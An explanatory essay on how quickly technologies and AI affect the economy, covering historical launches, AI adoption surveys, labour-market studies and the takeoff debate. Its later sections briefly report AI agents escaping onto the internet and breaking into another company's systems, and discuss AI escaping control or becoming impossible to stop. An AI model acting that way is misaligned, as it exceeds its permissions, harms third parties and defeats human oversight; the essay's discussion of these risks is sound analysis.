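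The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic is a closer match to a modern product launch. Crowds celebrated it in the streets in 1858, and it sped up short messages by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. The next working cable didn't come for another eight years, mostly because its promoters struggled to find support.

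The 16 measures of product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. This is partly because a rich or determined builder can set a record for size without waiting for customers to want it. Measures of a whole industry's output or of a technology's value for money depend on many people's decisions, which probably makes them smoother.

Penicillin spread as a syphilis treatment without a measured jump in results. Grace reports that it seems to have been hardly more effective than its predecessor for patients who completed treatment. But it was far less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to accept it. Even so, the survey found no discontinuity in US syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

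### Takeoffs without jumps

A rough calculation suggests that most sales takeoffs happen without a large jump in capability. AI Impacts found that clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per measure per year. If jumps and takeoffs were unrelated, only about 0.5 percent of takeoffs would follow such a jump within five years. Counting all 88 jumps of at least ten years, rather than the 14 that were both large and clear, would raise this to about 3 percent.

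The true share is probably higher, because a jump in capability should increase sales, and because most of the discontinuities happened after 1800, so including the centuries before then lowers the average. But jumps would have to be many times more common just before takeoffs than at other times to account for most takeoffs. Since a fivefold rise in sales is typical of successful household products, sudden uptake without a large jump in capability must be fairly common among technologies that succeed.

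The products may still have been improving. A measure that had been doubling every year would have to grow about 2,000-fold in a single year to count as ten years ahead of its trend. A product could therefore double in quality and halve in price in the year before its takeoff without AI Impacts' method recording anything unusual. We would expect this pattern if, as Agarwal and Bayus suggest, competing firms steadily improve a crude early product until people want it.

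## How soon after a launch do economic effects appear?

The companies that make a product see an economic effect as soon as sales jump, but effects on other people's output, jobs and pay usually take much longer. Aviation took about thirty years to become a large industry, and electric motors took about forty to transform American factories.

### Aviation from 1908 to 1938

By October 1911, three years after the Wrights' public flights, manufacturers around the world had sold about 1,500 aeroplanes, according to Scientific American's *The Business Side of Aviation*. At the average price given in the article, $5,000, these sales totaled $7.5 million. That total may be too high, because the article was promoting the industry. It also claims that over half a million people worked in some business connected with flight, which is more than 300 for every aeroplane sold. Exhibition flights were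 one of the few good sources of income, and Meyer thinks that interest in them peaked in 1910.

The First World War created the first large market for aeroplanes. The US Congress set aside $640 million for aeronautics (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *WWI Production*), about 85 times the value of all the aeroplanes sold up to 1911. By the end of the war, American manufacturers were building at least 12,000 aircraft a year. At the peak they employed about 175,000 or 200,000 people (the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The U.S. Aircraft Industry During World War I* gives both figures). Companies also began to replace lone inventors, owning about a quarter of the wartime patents in Meyer's data, up from a tenth or less before the war.

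Most of the American aircraft industry disappeared when wartime orders stopped. Within a year of the armistice, it had lost 90 percent of its wartime capacity, and by 1921 it employed only 4,000 people, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *American Aircraft Manufacturing Between the Wars*. Alfred Lawson built an airliner in 1919 but could not sell it, because surplus military aircraft were much cheaper.

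Passenger airlines grew out of airmail. By 1925 the US Post Office was flying 14 million letters and packages a year. The government then handed the routes to private companies and soon began paying them by weight. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years* describes how one of these companies, Western Air Express, experimented with operating on fares alone. It carried 5,000 passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco in a year, with a perfect safety record, but could not survive without mail payments.

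American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, with the number doubling about every seven and a half months. In 1930 they carried more than 40,000 a month, according to *Air Transportation and Travel*. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight from New York to Paris in May 1927 set off a rush to invest in aviation and may have contributed to the passenger boom. The new mail payments and the Ford Trimotor, the first successful American airliner, both date from 1926 and may also have contributed.

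In 1938 the American aircraft industry had only 36,000 workers and $131 million in sales, and its output was smaller than the bicycle industry's. Rapid expansion began the following year, as the country prepared for another war. Because governments paid for both of the industry's great expansions, the thirty-year delay partly reflects when the wars occurred, not just how long the technology needed.

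### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation of such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Computers had become common in American offices without a visible improvement in productivity, and David found a precedent in the dynamo, or electric generator. Thomas Edison had a working light bulb in 1879 and soon ran power stations in New York and London. Yet by 1900 electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

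In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how manufacturers moved away from this system between 1880 and 1930. At first many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Later they used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive.

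Most of the benefits depended on getting rid of the shafts, which only unit drive did. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead. They could alter one department without stopping the others. Materials moved through the plant faster, so the same equipment produced more.

Factories were slow to switch from steam to electricity mainly because the old ones still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building and machines. Anyone who needs a new factory should build an electric one, but the owner of the steam-powered factory saves $10,000 a year by keeping it. If cheaper electricity cuts the new factory's running costs to $65,000, its total cost falls to $95,000, and the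 owner should switch. When many owners have similar factories, a gradual fall in the price of electricity can make them all switch within a few years.

David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturers did much the same. The real price of electricity fell substantially after 1914–17, as large regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturers also needed architects and engineers who could design an electric factory for each kind of product, and who had to learn how from the first electric factories.

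The effect on productivity was large once it came. Total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it rose 76 percent, more than twice its total gain over those decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something they shared rather than a few separate inventions.

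Besides electricity, they shared a rise in wages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 factory wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the surge required both electricity and higher wages. If they are right, the forty-year delay depended partly on when wages rose, and other technologies need not take as long.

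### The web and the productivity boom of the late 1990s

David's comparison looked prescient a few years later. US output per hour of work, which had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, grew about one percentage point faster in the second half of the 1990s.

Economists disagreed about how much computers contributed to the speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two thirds of it to information technology, counting both the production of computers and their use in other industries. Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?*, thought that part of it was a temporary effect of the economic boom and found the rest in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, with no speed-up in the remaining 88 percent of the private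 economy. They agreed that companies were making computers much more efficiently, but disagreed about whether using computers had made offices and shops more productive.

Productivity growth picked up around 1995, but the web itself cannot have contributed much at first. Even at the end of 1999, online shopping made up only 0.6 percent of US retail sales, according to the US Census Bureau. The share was about 4 percent in 2009 and 11 percent in 2019. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns raised it from about 12 to 16 percent in a single quarter, as much as it had risen in all the years up to 2009. It then fell and did not reach 16 percent again until about 2024.

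Productivity growth slowed again after about 2004, although online retail kept expanding. The web transformed some industries, such as music and newspapers, but its effect on economy-wide productivity is hard to see in the statistics.

### Smartphones and app-based businesses

The first businesses to grow out of the iPhone sold software for it. Apple had paid outside developers a total of $1 billion by June 2010, two years after the App Store opened. The total reached $15 billion in January 2014 and $70 billion in June 2017. Payments averaged about $4 billion a year between June 2010 and January 2014, and about $16 billion a year from then until June 2017.

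Companies that used the phone to sell something else took longer. Uber, whose app lets people order a car ride, started in San Francisco in 2010. By 2018 customers were spending about $50 billion a year through the app, but Uber did not report an annual operating profit until 2023, sixteen years after the iPhone went on sale. As with the electric motor, the business depended on more than the device. Both drivers and passengers needed smartphones, and many cities had to change their taxi rules.

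A technology can reach nearly everyone without visibly raising measured productivity. US productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year in the 2010s, the decade in which most Americans got a smartphone. However, output statistics miss much of what people gained, because most maps, messages and video calls are free.

### How much workers use AI

Generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, spread faster than the personal computer and the internet did. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which combines nine surveys of over 40,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, reports that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a paper by the economists behind the tracker, estimates that about 39 percent of adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024,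 less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, while the internet had reached about 20 percent after two years.

These comparisons are somewhat biased in AI's favor, because even someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month on an office computer counts as a user. A company that put a computer on someone's desk in 1985 had paid thousands of dollars for it and presumably expected that person to use it often.

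The tracker therefore also estimates how much time people spend using AI and how much time it saves them. The November and May figures come from *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| | November 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | – | 6.3% | 5.3% |
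| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | – | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The share of workers using the technology fell by almost five points between May and August. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, because the surveys average about 4,500 people each. Summer holidays or a change in who answered could explain it, and one reading is not enough to show that use has peaked.

If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the August figures mean that they spend about 13 percent of their working time with AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week, and save about two hours. Use and savings vary widely. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults that summer, found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI even once a month. Another 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the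 hours saved.

People in the same job also differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", because AI has spread to many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Many workers could therefore start using AI for tasks their colleagues already use it for, even if the technology stopped improving.

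A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. In a Census Bureau business survey, about 4 percent of American firms said in autumn 2023 that they had recently used it to produce goods or services, and about 9 percent said so two years later. When the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, the share rose to about 17 percent, so estimates depend heavily on the wording. The share of firms may also be lower because most firms are very small and employees often use AI without any decision by their employer.

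### Productivity, pay and hiring since 2022

A time saving of 2.1 percent would raise output per hour by about the same amount if people spent the saved time on equally productive work. Spread over the three years and nine months since ChatGPT's launch, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year, or a little over half the increase in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so the effect would be hard to see in national statistics. The estimate leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI.

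Survey estimates of time savings depend on people judging their own savings correctly, and they may not. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

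Other workplace studies have measured clear gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed a comparison between workers who had it and those still waiting. The assistant increased the problems workers solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

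Gains like these do not necessarily change pay or employment. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than a percent or two.

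The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The fall occurred mainly in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping people do it. It remained when they excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do from home.

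Their comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm equally, so a general hiring freeze cannot explain the result. A cause that affects junior office staff more than others is harder to rule out. For example, a firm that expects a weak year may stop hiring trainee programmers but keep hiring cleaners, regardless of AI.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found almost the opposite pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to decide which were most exposed to AI. They found what they call a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Slightly smaller annual raises would not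 produce such a large loss, so the 6.7 percent probably refers to the level of pay.

The effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent for top earners. This pattern is a reason to doubt the result, because the method works only if pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel. Restaurants and hotels had to raise wages quickly after the pandemic to attract staff, so pay in exposed service jobs could have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI.

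The two studies' findings on employment are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8 percent of an occupation, a 16 percent fall in their number would reduce its total employment by only 1.3 percent, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The studies' findings on pay are harder to reconcile, because the payroll records showed that employers mainly adjusted how many people they employed.

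### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report tried to measure the effect on white-collar work as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, wrote it with RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help workers adapt to AI. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), the nonprofit's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

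In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) extended the growth of white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown conclude that employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

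They call AI only a possible cause because, at about the same time, interest rates rose, making it more expensive for companies to expand, and many companies cut back after hiring far more people than usual during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT came out, before many employers could have reorganised their work around it, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline, even if it later prolonged it.

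The size of the gap also depends on the trend. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the projected number of jobs, and the projection covers almost seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend even without AI, for example because fewer people were entering the workforce, there would be no gap.

Job advertisements provide some evidence of an effect of AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it had barely changed in the economy as a whole. But the average includes the pandemic hiring boom, which was especially strong in technology companies. If interest rates fall and the gap keeps widening, AI will be a more convincing explanation.

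### Effects that came quickly

Other companies, investors and some governments reacted to the famous launches long before productivity changed. By October 1911, at least fifty American firms were making aeroplane parts, according to Scientific American. Shares in Netscape, which Marc Andreessen co-founded after leaving the Mosaic team, went on sale at $28 in August 1995 and ended their first day at $58.25. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, largely to build data centres for AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch, although governments were slower to respond to the web and the smartphone.

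These reactions can be fast because they depend on what a few people expect and don't require millions of people to change how they work. Some are large enough to be economic effects themselves. For example, building a data centre adds to a country's output and employs construction workers, even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

Investors who are right about a technology can also misjudge its timing. The Nasdaq index, which contained many internet companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, while online shopping's share of US retail sales kept rising.

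## Does gradual progress in AI mean gradual effects on the world?

Researchers who worry about AI have argued for years about *AI takeoff*, the transition from AI that roughly matches people to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. They disagree about how fast it will be and whether the economy will change noticeably before it starts. Both determine how much warning governments and companies would get.

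In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that this dispute explains much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who are not very worried have come to expect human-level AI within a few years, but they think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. Cotra imagines that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. One person could answer 2 and another 100, even if they agree about 2028.

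### Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, wrote in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that he expected a "slow takeoff." He defined this as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output usually grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

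He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one, because that is easier, and that the worse one will already have an enormous effect. Competition should ensure this, because if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much to train one that could transform the economy, and would have wanted the six months of extraordinary profits.

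Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, answered the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of online messages. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will precede a powerful one, but not that its effect will be nearly as large. He argues that an earlier design with 95 percent of the technology may not have even 10 percent of the impact. As examples, he says that no company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas reached a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. He also says that chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours, have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

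Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is weak because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build rockets. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain that evolved for other purposes can produce an ability that works in almost every field.

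His other comparison is with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. If those new neutrons together split an average of 0.999 atoms, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. AI that helps to improve AI could cross a similar threshold.

If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements, and k is less than 1, each original improvement results in a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) improvements, counting the original. That total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Anyone measuring the pace of research would therefore notice k approaching 1, provided that it rose slowly enough. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it, but Yudkowsky thinks the interval could be a month or an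 hour.

Yudkowsky also expects rules and habits to keep weaker AI from raising output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time, because trials and approvals take much longer than the design. Perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade or to hiring foreigners. He therefore expects world output to stay on its old trend until an AI can get around such obstacles. By then, he thinks, it will be too late to stop that AI.

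One of his examples is the Wright brothers. He says their prototypes did not merely fly "80% slower" than the successful machine. Their flights do not support this claim very well, since the flights grew longer step by step from 1903 to 1905. But the 1905 machine is a good example of an earlier design that had little impact.

Events since 2021 have partly supported both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI performance to grow fairly continuously and predictably, and on the broadest measures it has, although the pace has increased. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend, and so far it has. His explanation fits less well, because rules have not kept AI out of offices. About four in ten American workers use it, but it saves most of them little time.

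Economic output may be a poor measure of AI's effects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes researchers who value the American "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimate that it grows by 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The dollar figure is less than 1 percent of the country's output, so the growth barely shows up in conventional statistics.

Even if the AI industry grew much larger, its size might not reflect how capable its systems had become. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can produce and half on things it cannot, such as housing, and always want both in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half 10 times cheaper, a basket that cost $100 costs $55, and the economy can produce about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $50, and the economy can produce twice as many. The additional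 thousandfold drop in cost, which might reflect an enormous gain in capability, adds only about 10 percent to output.

Christiano now thinks AI might take over all AI research within several months to several years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, September 2026). Improved AI would then mean more and better AI researchers. In the six months after that, he thinks, algorithms could improve more than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes this would produce superintelligence. By the AI Impacts formula, though, nine years of progress in six months is a discontinuity of 8.5 years, so the change could fall below the threshold researchers used for substantial discontinuities in ships and guns.

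Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw very little chance of making that transition "in a way that looks smooth" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 economic test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output in 2028, the four years of 19 percent growth would have had to start by 2024, and they did not. That outcome would be a fast takeoff, which Christiano had earlier given a probability of about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His test could still be met if superintelligence took several years to transform the economy, but the boom would then come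 too late to serve as a warning.

Someone watching only economic statistics would have missed the warnings of 2026. A review of the year by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes agents that could automate hours of programming, an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a national intelligence service, and OpenAI agents that got out onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. (So8res is Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book of the same name.)

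### How lumpy is innovation?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky about this for more than a decade. He too expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to spread across the world rather than start in one system that leaves all others behind. For one system to get that far ahead, innovation in AI would have to be unusually lumpy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that research on innovation usually finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that big ideas need many small ones to make them work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives the example of locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly.

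Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that used no human knowledge of the board game Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson compared this to a single large earthquake, which should not much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson would also change his mind if a few machine learning papers received an unusually large share of the field's citations, which he would expect if progress there were much lumpier than elsewhere. Most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. This distribution is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve.

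Even under the standard curve, a few papers receive a large share of citations. If the logarithms of citation counts have a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 11 percent of all citations, and the top 10 percent receive about 43 percent. A field's citations would have to be much more concentrated than that to count as evidence against Hanson.

Hanson acknowledges that the test would be weaker if scientists cite papers according to their rank within a field. The best paper of the year might then get a similar share of citations whether it is slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better, and citations would look the same in every field, however lumpy its progress. Hanson thinks this unlikely and suggests that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

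His forecasts have held up less well than his argument. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers told him they were not close to it. Seven years later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But progress can be much faster than someone expected and still be smooth, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete show no very large jumps.

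Even if Hanson is right about innovation, effects on the world could still be lumpy, as they were with Mosaic. His evidence is more relevant to whether one company could suddenly get far ahead of the others, and has little bearing on how quickly people will start using what the companies produce.

### When the next system arrives before the last one is in use

In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the economic value of AI could jump even if its capabilities improve steadily. In his view, companies would need to do a lot of tedious work to build intermediate AI systems into their operations. They would need to do far less for a later system that could join a company like a new remote employee, using the same software and message channels as other staff. If that system arrived before companies had finished adapting to the intermediate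 ones, much of the value of both would appear at once.

A company should skip the intermediate system if

time to integrate it > wait for the easier system + time to integrate the easier system

Suppose a bank would need 36 months to reorganise its work around today's AI, and a better system that takes three months to install will be available in 24 months. The bank would have the better system running nine months before it finished reorganising around today's AI. If today's AI would have cut its costs by 5 percent and the better system cuts them by 20 percent, outsiders would see no savings for 27 months and then 20 percent all at once.

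The bank has to guess how long the wait will be, and a wrong guess is costly. Still, rapid progress makes waiting tempting. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about a hundredfold in two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the spread of any AI system is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions change. It rejects the idea that a sufficiently capable system could simply drop into an organisation. A hospital, for example, has to work out who is responsible for a mistake, how staff will check the system's work and what the law permits. Making the system more capable does not settle these questions, and it may raise new ones because people will want to give the system more dangerous work.

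The evidence on ease of adoption is mixed. Use of "thinking" models jumped once GPT-5 began choosing them for ChatGPT's users, which is a small-scale example of Aschenbrenner's mechanism. But those users were individuals who had nothing to reorganise, whereas American manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with Aschenbrenner about the technology and believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they side with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, expecting growth in advanced economies of perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider anything above 10 percent extremely unlikely, whereas Aschenbrenner had written that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. On employment, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes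 the "patient", who expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually over several decades, from the "alarmed", who expect it to replace much office work within about ten years.

Part of the delay may come from the technology rather than from institutions, because AI does worse at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared published forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest pace, and Naam adds that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, some of what looks like slow adoption is adoption at a normal pace of AI that is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest.

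### Do many separate bursts average out?

AI has thousands of uses, so its total effect could grow gradually even if each use takes off suddenly. Translation might take off one year, legal research the next, and warehouse robots five years later. Whether these jumps average out depends mainly on how closely they are connected.

Suppose AI could transform 100 activities of equal size. In any given year, each has the same expected gain and the same standard deviation, and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The relative variation of the total, meaning its standard deviation divided by its average, is then a fraction of the relative variation of a single activity:

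fraction = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of activities. With 100 independent activities, ρ is zero and the fraction is √(1 ÷ 100), or 10 percent. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the fraction is √(30.7 ÷ 100), or about 55 percent.

| Correlation between each pair | Variation compared with a single activity | Number of independent activities that would be equally smooth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 |
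| 0.05 | 24% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 2 |

Even a weak connection between activities matters because 100 activities form 4,950 pairs. Adding more activities hardly lowers the fraction, which never falls below √ρ, or about 55 percent when the correlation ρ is 0.3.

Suppose each of 100 activities has a one-in-ten chance of a burst in a given year, for an average of ten bursts a year. If the activities are independent, the standard deviation is 3, and most years have between 7 and 13 bursts. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 17. In one standard model of correlated bursts, where the chance of a burst varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, roughly four years in ten would have no bursts and one in nine would have more than 30.

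The total is also less smooth when activities differ in size. If one activity accounts for 30 percent of the total and 70 others for 1 percent each, the fraction is about 31 percent even if all are independent. Programming or AI research could conceivably be that important.

A single model now writes code, deciphers old letters and solves mathematics problems, so a better version can improve thousands of products on the same day. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks humans can learn so many tasks so quickly because of only a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing what other people already know, and that almost every task requires these abilities at close to the human level. Once AI reaches that level, it should begin to beat people at many tasks at about the same time, even if the abilities themselves improved gradually.

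The alternative is an economy of many specialised AI services, with separate firms supplying translation, planning, testing and so on. The engineer Eric Drexler described such an economy in a report that Hanson discusses in Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah expected that a single general system, once someone could build it, would outperform such a collection at most tasks. Hanson replied that people have long overestimated how large firms will grow and how easy it is to build large software without internal structure. So far, users seem to have preferred general systems. General-purpose models produced the bursts in both mathematics and code-breaking in autumn 2026, within weeks of each other.

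The uses of AI mostly have capability in common, but they face different obstacles to adoption. A programmer can start using a new model the day it comes out. A drug company has to run clinical trials, a builder still needs bricks and workers, and a carmaker needs permission to put a driverless car on the road. These differences can make the effects of a single jump in capability gradual. If one model makes 100 activities possible on the same day, and the delays before people adopt it for each activity are spread evenly over 20 years, five activities change each year.

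If something then removes many obstacles at once, the remaining changes happen close together. Suppose 20 activities have changed after four years, and a new system then cuts the remaining wait to at most two years everywhere. The other 80 would change at 40 a year, eight times the old rate. A system that companies could adopt as easily as they hire staff would have this effect, and so might a recession that forced many employers to cut costs at the same time. The correlation that matters is therefore between the dates when each activity's last obstacle disappears, and nobody has measured it for AI.

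### Where the comparison with famous launches is weak

These four launches show that a technology can improve steadily and still be adopted suddenly. But people remember them because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how likely this is for AI.

People also chose to use these products. An aeroplane or a browser affected almost nobody until someone bought, flew or installed it, so the number of users limited the effects. AI can affect people who never adopted it. The company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 had not agreed to be involved, and an employer can replace a worker with AI whether or not the worker wants to use it. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to uses that need an organisation's consent, and much less to theft, sabotage or an AI system that has escaped control.

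In all the earlier cases, the technology spread only as fast as people could copy one another. Pilots needed months of practice, manufacturers needed factories, and Mosaic's users had to hear about the program and install it. A company with enough computers can immediately run thousands of copies of a trained model, each starting with everything the original learned. So the rates of imitation that marketing researchers measured for dishwashers and televisions may be a poor guide to how quickly AI agents adopt one another's methods.

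AI does more to build its successors than any earlier technology did. People designed each new generation of aeroplanes, and although the web helped programmers to share code, people still wrote it. According to Mowshowitz, METR credited research work by AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, and found no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

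Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of the work. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long. After a first doubling of 12 months, the next two would take 9 months and just under 7, and in principle the infinite series would fit into four years. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the intervals grow instead, from 12 months to 18 and then 27. Researchers do not know which case is closer to the truth for AI, and a shortage of computers could slow the loop in either.

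Informed people still disagree, but less than they used to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. Both thought that even the lower estimate was high enough to justify serious plans.

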